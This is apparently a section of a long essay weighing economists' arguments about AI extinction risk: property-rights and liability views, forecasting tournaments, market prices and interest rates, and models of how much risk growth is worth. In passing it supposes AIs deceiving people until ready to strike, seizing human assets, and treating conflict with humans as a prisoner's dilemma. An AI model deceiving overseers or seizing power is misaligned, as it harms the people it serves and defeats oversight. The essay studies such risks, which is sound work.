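The argument depends on the assumption that AI affects the world mainly through organizations that choose to use it. Full automation would weaken that assumption, because AI could do much of the work of adoption, such as rewriting old software and designing factories. Power plants and permits would still take time, but illegal uses can skip most of the delay. A hospital may need years to adopt an AI system safely, while someone who wants to start a pandemic needs a capable model and a laboratory that will fill the order. In 2026 Smith raised his estimate of civilizational collapse or extinction to about 10 percent because of this kind of misuse. He told Shapira that Chad Jones, an economist who studies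 growth, had also come to expect AI's possible harms to arrive before its greatest benefits.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities. Someone could agree with them about the median and still put the chance of extinction at 5 percent.

### Competition, law and property

Hanson's argument covers more extreme futures, including ones in which AIs own much of the world's wealth. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he predicted "lawful capitalism", with many organizations supplying many AIs of similar ability. Developers would monitor and test their systems because they and their customers would suffer most of the harm from failures. The worst failures would resemble a military coup or a manager stealing from a firm's owners, which usually do little harm to the rest of the world. Where outsiders might suffer more, he was willing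 to extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. Cowen quoted the argument in *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) and called it "common sense throughout".

Hanson considered a "grabby" revolution, in which AIs and their allies seize other people's assets and most humans die. He observed that humans could do the same to each other. For example, working adults could kill all the retirees and take their savings. In his view, economists don't think altruism is what mainly stops people from doing this. People fear punishment and disapproval, and anyone who starts a grabby revolution may be the target of the next one. AIs might therefore behave well without sharing human morals.

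In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive illustrated the last point with Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of wealth outside federal property. The other 49 states could change the law and take it, but then no state's property would be safe. AIs might leave human property alone for the same reason. But they might also find a way to rob humans without alarming one another. European settlers in America took land from Indigenous people for centuries while enforcing property rights among themselves.

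Hanson's legal order could survive full automation without protecting people who own no assets. He accepted that almost everyone could lose their wages in a sudden change, and that most humans might starve without charity. He proposed insurance that would pay out from a global portfolio of AI-related assets if machines suddenly took most jobs.

If AIs can break the law, Robin Hanson's argument depends on whether anyone is strong enough to punish them. It therefore requires many AIs of similar ability, a point he and Yudkowsky disputed in 2008. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a legal scholar and a philosopher, used game theory to argue that existing law makes violence more likely. They modeled humans and human-level AIs as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. In Lawfare, they explained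 that threats of punishment add no deterrence because the AIs already expect humans to be as aggressive as possible. A right not to be switched off wouldn't reliably keep humans safe either. They suggest giving AIs rights to make contracts and own property, so that AIs have something to lose from a conflict.

This partly supports Hanson, who also warned against enslaving AIs that might resent it. But it means the law he relies on would have to change first.

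### Cowen's demand for a model

Cowen made a different argument in May 2023 on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk. He said he had asked many well-informed people for "any actual mathematical model of this process" by which AI would end the world. Researchers had built models of Covid and climate change that others could test against data, he said, but after about 20 years of serious discussion about AI, "there isn't a single model done. Period. Flat out." He invited safety advocates to "join the discourse of science" instead of writing long online essays that "just stack arguments vertically".

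Some respondents pointed to existing models. Ajeya Cotra had estimated when developers would have enough computing power for human-level AI, and Tom Davidson had modeled how quickly AI might go from automating some work to automating all of it. Neither model shows how a catastrophe would happen. Joseph Carlsmith came closer by dividing the danger into six steps and multiplying the probabilities he gave them, which produced a risk of about 5 percent by 2070. But his probabilities are judgments, and nobody can test them against data as Cowen wanted. Another respondent built a simulation in which alignment improves at first and then collapses once AI becomes better at deception than humans are at oversight. The respondent said that neither he nor Cowen considered it real evidence.

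Others thought the request was unreasonable. One asked how anyone ten million years ago could have modeled the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, and there was no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate.

Cowen's request for a model also fits badly with his own essay. If nobody can foresee AI's long-run effects, nobody can build such a model, whether or not the danger is real. The lack of a model is good evidence of safety only if a real danger would have produced the data to build one, as an epidemic produces case counts. Optimists also lack a tested model in which superhuman AIs respect human property.

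Economists have since written formal models of how much to spend on reducing the risk. In his lecture, Leigh described one by Jones that gives no weight to future generations. Some versions justify spending 1 percent of GDP a year, and the baseline version justifies more than 8 percent. Pethokoukis told readers of Faster, Please! about another model, in which people with typical attitudes to risk would accept only an extinction risk below one in 100,000. These models need a probability of catastrophe as an input, so they can't show whether it is high or low, but they do show that even a small probability can matter a great deal in ordinary economics.

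### What forecasters and economists predict

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that about half of the 169 participants were specialists and the rest were superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions. They made and discussed forecasts in four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. According to Longterm Wiki, the debate did little to narrow the gap between the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction (3 percent) and the superforecasters' (0.38 percent).

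By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
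| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the less worried group underestimated it more. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The specialists were further off on the cost of green hydrogen, for example. Individual forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of existential risk, so the results do not show whose estimate of extinction is better.

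In 2025 the institute started LEAP, a regular survey of more than 300 experts. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the median expert expected AI's impact by 2040 to be comparable to that of electricity or cars. The experts gave a 32 percent chance that AI would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, along with AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public, from October 2025 to February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for annual economic growth in 2050 was only 3.5 percent. Their reasons included the decades that electricity and computers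 took to raise productivity and the years needed to build power plants. Some also mentioned existential risk as a possible extreme outcome. The experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

Forecasts of catastrophe depend on the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates that LEAP experts gave in May and June 2026 of the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years. Their median was 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Someone who accepts both figures and moves 30 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one should raise their overall estimate by 2.4 points. Forecasters who wrongly expected slow progress therefore have a reason to worry more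 now, though their errors do not prove the specialists right about extinction.

### Training, selection or ideology?

Training in economics seems to make less difference to forecasts about AI than people assume. When the institute compared economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists on LEAP questions about AI progress, only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8 percent) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5 percent. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed more within groups than between them. These comparisons cover progress and economic effects, and the medians for catastrophe combine all the experts, so neither shows whether economists differ from the others on catastrophe. There is better evidence that the newsletter optimists discount catastrophe than that economists as a profession do.

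Selection probably explains some of the gap in the tournament. People who fear a danger are more likely to study it, and studying it exposes them to more arguments for taking it seriously. The gap could come from greater knowledge, who chose the field, or both. Selection can also skew surveys. In a 2023 poll by the research group AI Impacts, half of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 5 percent chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. But only 2,778 of about 20,000 invited researchers took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, declined because he thought many of the questions assumed a "doomer" perspective. If other skeptics did the same, the poll overstated the field's concern.

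The effect of ideology is harder to measure. Most of the newsletter optimists like markets and distrust regulators, so they may find arguments from competition and property especially convincing, and may be reluctant to believe in a danger that seems to require more government. But Yudkowsky, Alexander and Mowshowitz like markets too, and they reach the opposite conclusion about the risk. To separate the effect of ideology from those of training and selection, researchers would have to follow people from before they entered a field and record how their politics and estimates of the risk changed.

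## Do market prices show that AI catastrophe is unlikely?

Tyler Cowen thinks that people who expect an AI catastrophe should bet on one. They could short the market, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back for less after prices fall. They could also buy put options, contracts that pay the holder if a price falls below a set level before a set date. Few safety advocates do either, and Cowen suspects that they don't really expect a catastrophe. Other economists have looked at the wider market and asked whether share and bond prices are consistent with a serious risk of extinction.

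### Cowen's challenge

In October 2024 Cowen debated safety advocates at a conference in Berkeley. Many of them told him that catastrophe would come as a complete surprise, because a sufficiently capable AI would deceive people until it was ready. He replied in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* that if share prices won't fall even partly in advance, then nothing that happens before the catastrophe will persuade the investors whose trades set those prices. He argued that safety advocates who expect no warning are therefore predicting that their own ideas will never spread. Cowen took this as a sign of a weak argument, and asked why anyone should believe something now if twenty more years of evidence wouldn't make it more convincing to others.

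Cowen made a cheaper proposal in August 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*. The journalist Tom Chivers had objected that shorting was a terrible idea if AI boosted the economy enormously, as he expected, and pointless if AI killed everyone, which he saw some risk of. Cowen told people like Chivers to keep their shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that pay only after a very large fall. If they were wrong, they could think of the money as a mistaken insurance policy. Most bad scenarios, he wrote, pass through a period of alarm in which the puts would pay "well before everyone dies". He was unimpressed by people who pointed to their AI shares, since shares can earn a normal return even for someone who is completely wrong about AI.

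### When a put option pays

Matthew Yglesias agreed with Chivers that fear of AI does not imply a falling market. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) recalled that safety advocates had given him mostly bullish investment advice. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, or to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in stock. Some recommended options that pay if the whole market rises rapidly. Safety advocates believe that AI will become extremely powerful and that it might then kill everyone, and the first belief matters more for an ordinary investor. Someone who sees a 90 percent chance that shares will triple and a 10 percent chance of extinction still expects 2.7 times the money on average. Yglesias concluded that the opposite of the safety view, in market terms, is "it's all a bubble".

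He found it "a little embarrassing" for safety advocates that their investments look so much like those of AI optimists. The similarity is equally awkward for the optimists, because we can't tell from a high share price which group is right.

Cowen's proposal does get around the expected boom, since a person can hold shares and puts together. Whether the puts are worth buying depends on how the catastrophe arrives. Suppose that shares in an index fund cost $100, and that for 50 cents Anna can buy a put that lets her sell one share for $60 at any time in the next year. She spends $5,000 on 10,000 of these puts. (The prices are invented.)

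If AI systems start shutting down power grids in March and the fund falls to $30, Anna can buy shares at $30 and use her puts to sell them at $60, earning $300,000. If people then lose control of AI completely in November, she will have had eight months to spend the money, perhaps on safety research. But if the AI systems behave well until the day they kill everyone, the fund might trade at $120 that morning. Her puts would be worthless, and her other assets would be of no use to her after that day.

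The puts would also pay out in an ordinary crash. If ordinary crashes return only $3,000 of Anna's $5,000 in an average year, because sellers charge more than they expect to pay out, she needs another $2,000 a year on average from AI catastrophe to break even. That requires a 1-in-150 chance each year of an AI catastrophe that sinks the market first.

| Yearly chance of AI catastrophe | Share of catastrophes with a crash first | Average yearly result |
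|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | all | gain of $1,900 |
| 1.3% | half | loss of $50 |
| 1.3% | none | loss of $2,000 |
| 5% | half | gain of $5,500 |
| 5% | one in ten | loss of $500 |

Scott Alexander's estimate of 33 percent comes to about 1.3 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly over 30 years. At that level, Anna roughly breaks even if half of all catastrophes give a warning. Someone far more worried than Alexander should still keep the money if they expect a warning in only one case out of ten. A put at $60 also pays nothing if the fund suddenly rises to $250 and then loses half its value within the same year. People buy insurance even though they lose money on it on average, because money is worth more to them after a disaster, so Cowen could still recommend the puts in borderline cases. Even so, declining to buy them is weak evidence that someone is insincere.

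In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that professional traders would do no better than Anna, because they profit from foresight only if other people later come to agree with them. Some investors bought options early in the Covid pandemic and made large profits because within weeks everyone could see that there was a pandemic. With AI, everyone may never agree that the end is near, so prices may never adjust. Traders who bet on extinction would be fired if they were wrong and would not live to profit if they were right. In Yudkowsky's view, today's prices therefore reflect what investors will believe in a few years, not whether they will be alive after that. He thought an approaching asteroid would be different, since people could agree in advance that it was coming.

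This is a good answer for people who expect a sudden end, but many safety advocates don't expect one. They hope that smaller disasters will frighten governments into acting, and such disasters would probably frighten investors too. Cowen's challenge is therefore much harder for them to dismiss, although the table shows that they also need a fairly high estimate of the yearly risk.

### Have the arguments stopped persuading people?

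Cowen's 2024 post also claimed that most intelligent North Americans interested in the subject had by then heard the arguments for catastrophe and were "most decidedly not persuaded". *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, published by Our World in Data in November 2026, found that result in all five surveys it compared. It also cited a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

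The poll result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the arguments had reached their limit, though it doesn't refute Cowen outright. He was writing about people who follow the subject, and the poll also included people who don't. A person can be "somewhat concerned" about a danger and still think it very unlikely. A single poll also can't show how many people changed their minds after 2024. But Noah Smith, the kind of well-informed reader Cowen had in mind, raised his estimate of the risk in 2026.

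The polls also weaken Cowen's case for inferring beliefs from market prices. Technology shares reached a record in October 2026, a month after most Americans told Quinnipiac that they were worried about human survival. Ideas about AI risk can evidently spread widely without lowering share prices.

### Why share prices reveal so little

Fears about AI sometimes move prices in advance. In February 2026 a Citrini Research blog post imagined AI pushing unemployment above 10 percent and setting off a financial crisis by 2028. The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) reported that the post briefly shook Wall Street and hit software companies' shares. Cowen dismissed the post as "incorrect right off the bat". The episode supports him in one respect, because it shows that investors will react to a frightening story about AI long before anything has happened.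 But that story was about profits and jobs, not human extinction, so investors would still be alive to collect on their trades.

The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* reported a larger fall on November 5, when the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, linked the fall to worries about how companies were financing AI, whether their spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. None of these worries depends on whether AI is dangerous. An investor who doubts that data centers will earn back their cost is closer to the "bubble" view, which both optimists and safety advocates reject. The fall doesn't prove the bubble view right either, since AI companies can borrow too much to build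 something that works. And a put like Anna's, which pays only after a 40 percent fall, would have been worthless if it had expired that day.

Share prices would be ambiguous even without such distractions. In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish point out that a stock index leaves out private companies, such as OpenAI at the time. Advanced AI could also raise both future profits and the interest rate that investors use to value them. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today at an interest rate of 5 percent, but less than $7 at 31 percent. The profit would have to be about nine times as large to keep the share price the same.

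Extinction risk is especially hard to detect from market prices. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, showed that the relative price of two assets that pay out on the same date does not depend on the chance of extinction. Nobody would be alive to collect on either asset, so the risk lowers both prices by the same proportion. It can show up only in interest rates, which reflect the price of future money relative to present money.

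### The argument from interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in January 2023, using the real interest rate, which is the interest rate after subtracting expected inflation. Suppose Ben can spend a dollar today or lend it for a year at a real interest rate *r*. Lending is less attractive if he is impatient, if he might not live to be repaid, or if he expects to be richer next year, when an extra dollar will matter less to him. Let *ρ* be his impatience, *h* the chance that humanity goes extinct during the year, and *g* the growth in his consumption. A last number, *γ*, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to him, which economists call the curvature of utility. Ben is indifferent between spending and lending when

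(1 + *r*) × (1 − *h*) = (1 + *ρ*) × (1 + *g*)^*γ*

When the numbers are small, this is very close to

*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *γg*

If most people are like Ben, borrowers have to offer about this much to get their money. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *γ* at 1, the formula gives:

| What people expect | *g* | *h* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, no risk of extinction | 2% | 0 | 3% |
| Ordinary growth, 2% yearly risk of extinction | 2% | 2% | 5% |
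| Explosive growth, no risk of extinction | 30% | 0 | 31% |

Real interest rates were far below 31 percent. The British government sold a 50-year bond at minus 2.4 percent in the autumn of 2021, and the American 30-year rate ended 2022 at 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues also built a fuller model in which human-level AI might arrive in any year. Following forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, they set the chance of arrival at 2 percent a year until 2030, rising later to 4 percent. They assumed a 15 percent chance that such AI would cause extinction and an 85 percent chance that it would bring growth of 30 percent a year. The model gave a 30-year rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent with no prospect of such AI. A 50 percent chance of such AI arriving by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points.

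They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were making an enormous mistake. In the second case, they calculated, people who bet on rising rates could share a gain of about $1 trillion from American government bonds alone. Yudkowsky directed his argument about dead traders at this claim, though they had already conceded that the bet would fail if AI killed everyone overnight. They also suggested borrowing, which works even then because a loan due after the end of the world never has to be repaid. The economist Bryan Caplan used the same idea in a bet with Yudkowsky by paying him in advance. But few lenders will make large, unsecured twenty-year loans, so safety advocates can't borrow enough to move interest rates.

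Low rates are evidence against the most dramatic forecasts, but they can't rule out the risks most experts have in mind. Spread evenly, the tournament experts' median estimate of 3 percent by 2100 adds only about 0.04 percentage points to *r*. Alexander's 33 percent over 30 years adds about 1.3 points. That should be noticeable, but the American 30-year rate rose by 2 points during 2022 alone, probably more because of inflation and the war in Ukraine than because of AI.

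The level of interest rates also cannot distinguish good AI outcomes from bad ones. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction from zero to 100 percent, their predicted interest rate rose only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. If optimists cite low rates as evidence against the safety advocates, those rates are therefore also evidence against an AI boom. Low rates fit best with the view that AI will change much less than either optimists or safety advocates expect.

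The formula also has weak points. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives a version in which uncertainty about growth lowers the rate, because people save more when they fear a bad year. This version subtracts half of *γ*² times the variance of growth. If *γ* is 2 and people expect growth of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points, *r* is 1 + 10 − 8, or 3 percent, and nobody would guess from the rate that they expected anything unusual.

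Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raised a different objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues had already allowed for one such case, in which growth keeps bringing new goods that people badly want. An extra dollar then stays valuable however rich people become, so expecting a boom gives them no reason to save less. Fear of extinction would still raise interest rates in that case, so a low rate might be stronger evidence against extinction than against a boom.

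The evidence that expected growth raises rates is fairly good. Chow and colleagues used professional forecasts from 89 countries and data on inflation-protected bonds, and found that real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth. For the effect of extinction risk, they had to rely on studies of individuals. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people plan less for a future they may not see, but investors may not respond the same way to a disputed argument about AI.

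The economists have kept revising the paper. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version still finds that real rates rise with growth across countries, and lists more models in which AI could speed up growth while real rates stay flat or fall.

### Bond yields around model releases

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at how interest rates changed when news about AI arrived, to avoid arguing about the right level of rates. In an October 2025 commentary in The Japan Times, they proposed to examine what people with "skin in the game" believe about AI. Their results, which also appeared in *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?*, showed that yields on long-term American government bonds fell around the release of major models, typically by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets at the current price, so it falls when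 the price rises. The drop was surprising because the formula above links both good news about growth and bad news about survival to higher yields.

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. To test whether chance could explain the falls in yields, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates and measured yields around those too. They then sorted the real releases by how forecasters on Metaculus changed their predictions for the arrival of general AI. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. Share prices, including Nvidia's, hardly reacted. The result is fairly solid for a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release. After a correction for the number of bonds tested, chance would produce it about 4 percent of the time, compared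 with 13 percent for a window of 30 days on each side.

The meaning of the result is much less clear. In the first version, *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi concluded that new models had led investors to expect less growth, a lower risk of extinction, or both. Marginal Revolution's post on a later version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), answered the question in the title "No". By July 2026 the two economists were arguing nearly the opposite, that investors do seem to take transformative AI seriously, because model releases move the price of bonds with no direct connection to AI.

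The size of the change is a reason to doubt that falling yields show investors have stopped fearing extinction. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release cut investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, if expected growth stayed the same. An extreme outcome is either extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the cuts add up to 2.9 points, so investors in late 2022 would have had to put the chance of extinction or utopia at 2.9 percent a year or more, when the entire 30-year real interest rate was below 2 percent. Andrews and Farboodi also found the numbers surprisingly large and looked for other explanations.

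Caleb Maresca of New York University explained how AI could lower interest rates in a paper whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If AI shifts wealth toward people who own shares, people who mainly hold safe bonds may expect to become poorer and therefore save more. In his model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. His earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), modeled people competing to own wealth before AI arrived, and the one-year rate rose to between 10 and 16 percent. Maresca's models thus produce very high or very low rates from the same technology, depending on who gains from it.

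Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offered another explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*: faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. If that is right, the cost of insuring the debt against default should also fall around releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren added the models that Andrews and Farboodi had left out. He found that yields rose by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the typical release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. With those releases included, the total effect of AI news on yields was hard to distinguish from zero. The rise might mean that investors fear models nobody can recall, or that they expect more growth from models anyone can use. Yields fit either explanation because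 *h* and *γg* push *r* in the same direction.

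## What would it cost to slow AI down?

Cowen's case for going ahead with AI rests on an argument about growth from his book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). He proposed that a society should aim for the highest rate of economic growth it can sustain, because small differences in the rate have enormous effects over time. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments*, he said that if growth over the past thousand years had been one percentage point lower, everyone would now live in extreme poverty and life expectancy would probably be about 40.

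He also objects to discounting the future because, for example, a society that discounts at 5 or 7 percent a year can end up valuing a nickel today above the survival of the whole world a few centuries from now.

Growth also saves lives. Cowen argued that happiness surveys understate the value of wealth because they leave out people who died for lack of a medicine that hadn't been invented yet. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this idea to AI in 2023, writing that letting people die by holding the technology back "is a form of murder". In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) recalled that he had leaned toward Andreessen's side of the debate.

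### Delay and compounding

Suppose a person consumes $40,000 a year, ordinary growth is 2 percent a year, and AI raises it to 2.5 percent.

| When AI arrives | Yearly consumption after 100 years |
|---|---|
| Never | $290,000 |
| Now | $473,000 |
| One year late | $470,000 |
| Ten years late | $450,000 |

Losing AI altogether would cost this person's descendants nearly 40 percent of their income, but a year's delay would cost them half a percent. Cowen's thousand-year example assumes that growth stays lower permanently, whereas a pause only postpones the faster growth. His argument is therefore strong against a ban but much weaker against a delay, unless the delay turns into a ban.

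The cost of waiting also depends on how much growth AI will bring, and forecasts differ by a factor of several hundred. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.66 percent in total over ten years. Cowen told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in January 2025 that AI might add half a percentage point a year to growth, because people and institutions would be slow to use it. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected growth of 3.5 percent a year even in the rapid scenario.

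In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) assumed growth of 20 to 30 percent a year, and they kept that assumption in their April 2026 revision. Today every new machine needs people to direct it, so the supply of workers limits output. If software could do all the thinking, companies could add computers and robots without adding workers, and output could eventually grow as fast as computing power. Growiec and Prettner believe this would require AI to take over the important decisions as well, because slow human decision-making would otherwise limit growth.

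The next table compares these forecasts with ordinary growth of 2 percent. The last column gives the yearly loss from a one-year delay for every $40,000 people would otherwise have had.

| Forecast | Growth added by AI | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 points | $26 |
| Cowen, January 2025 | 0.5 points | $200 |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey, 2025–26, if AI progress is rapid | 1.5 points | $580 |
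| Growiec and Prettner, April 2026, upper figure | 28 points | $8,600 |

Cowen's own estimate thus weakens his case for haste. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year adds up to a great deal over a lifetime, but people would lose little by waiting a year for it. They would lose far more if AI made the economy grow explosively, but the forecast of explosive growth depends on AI powerful enough to take decisions away from people, which is what safety advocates fear.

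When a study estimated that explosive growth from AI this century was "about as likely as not", Pethokoukis (2023) replied, "I'll take it!" in *Could AI really generate explosive economic growth?* But in *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) wrote that the economic argument behind a scenario called AI 2040 "isn't great". The different reactions may reflect the quality of the two forecasts, but an optimist who doubts that growth will be fast should also expect to lose less from a delay.

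Growth figures also don't show who gains. In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, a July 2026 episode of Conversations with Tyler, Acemoglu argued that automation alone will not bring shared prosperity, and that American wages grew after the Second World War largely because technology also created new tasks for workers. Cowen replied that wages are very high after all that automation, and that labor's share of income, properly measured, had fallen only from 62 to 60 percent. If Acemoglu is right, governments should care about the kind of AI that companies build as well as how soon it arrives.

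### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. He started from the price Americans put on their own safety. By that measure, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 an average American consumes in a year.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent for every year that people use it, but each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. If people value their lives at six years' consumption, the expected loss is 6 percent of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10 percent gain, so they should use AI. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent and they should switch it off at once.

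Even at 1 percent, they should not use it forever. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, so a year of life is worth more dollars. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. When that happens depends on *γ*, the curvature of utility from the interest-rate formula. If *γ* is 1, they should continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of one in three. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent.

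Jones then treated the danger as a single gamble that people take when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting for three rewards.

| *γ* | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
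| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is above 1, well-being has a ceiling. With *γ* at 2, a person who gets 6 units of well-being a year from today's consumption could never get more than 7, even from infinite wealth. Ordinary growth would already raise average well-being over the future to 6.5, with later years counting for less. Infinite wealth would add only half a unit out of 7, so it isn't worth an extinction risk above 7.1 percent. With *γ* at 1 or below, there is no ceiling, and people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth. Jones found that conclusion unappealing and noted that many economists use values of *γ* above 1.

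Longer lives change the answer because the ceiling on the value of extra wealth doesn't apply to them. Extra wealth is worth less the richer people already are, but a second century of life is worth about as much as the first. In the same formula, with *γ* at 2, ten extra years of life and no extra growth would justify a risk of 4.7 percent, almost as much as growth of 10 percent a year would. Most of the economic case for accepting the risk from AI therefore depends on AI improving medicine.

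If *γ* is 2, Cowen's half a percentage point of extra growth would justify a risk of only about 0.85 percent. An optimist could reply that AI with so small an effect on the economy would be too weak to kill everyone. That may be true of a machine takeover, but a model could help someone design a virus without adding much to GDP.

If AI brings only wealth, Cowen's refusal to discount the future makes the limit on acceptable risk even stricter. In Jones's model, that limit falls toward zero as people become more patient, because they put more value on the future they could lose. If AI also doubles life expectancy, patience can have the opposite effect. In one version of the model, the limit rises above 90 percent because so many later generations would enjoy the longer lives.

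Cowen expects humanity to have a shorter future than many people who worry about extinction do. He told Wiblin on Conversations with Tyler that his most likely forecast was about 10 billion people on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. He also agreed that his book ranks the stability of civilization alongside growth, so he has an ethical reason to care about catastrophe as well as delay.

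Jones's model has two features that probably make it too tolerant of risk. It treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people think extinction is much worse. It also offers only a choice between using AI now and never using it, although Jones acknowledged that people might wait until safety research has lowered the danger. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* added pauses to the model. The extension's author corrected an error in the code in August 2025 and found that some pause was best in certain cases.

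### A much stricter limit

Growiec and Prettner asked a similar question and reached a much stricter answer. In their main case, where AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year and *γ* is 1.5, a benevolent planner should still refuse AI if the immediate chance of extinction is above 0.28 percent. That limit rises to 45 percent if *γ* is 1 and falls to about one in 200,000 if *γ* is 2.

They also calculated what people should pay to remove the danger if nobody could stop AI. Even with *γ* at 1, removing a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5 percent of all consumption, every year. In an economy growing by 30 percent a year, people who paid that much would return to their old level of consumption in about seven years.

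Pethokoukis (2025), in *The economics of AI apocalypse*, read the first version of the paper as a sign that some safety advocates want to end AI development entirely. He objected that slightly different assumptions about risk and the value of the future would lead to different recommendations, and that nobody can prove which assumptions are right. He added that AI might help against pandemics, asteroids and other dangers, and quoted Andreessen's view that a machine has no goals and so cannot want to kill anyone. He still thought the paper helped the case for spending somewhat more on safety research, and suggested that a federally funded "moonshot" might be warranted.

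His objection about assumptions is a good one, particularly for Growiec and Prettner's assumption about how far today's consumption is above the minimum that keeps a person alive. In their model, the further above that minimum people are, the closer they are to the ceiling on well-being and the less they can gain from growth. Their results imply that they set today's consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, the minimum would then be less than a dollar a year, and a year of life would be worth more than 400 times yearly consumption, compared with six times in Jones's work. Using Jones's value of life in the same formula raises the limit from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. The 0.28 percent limit is therefore weak evidence against building AI.

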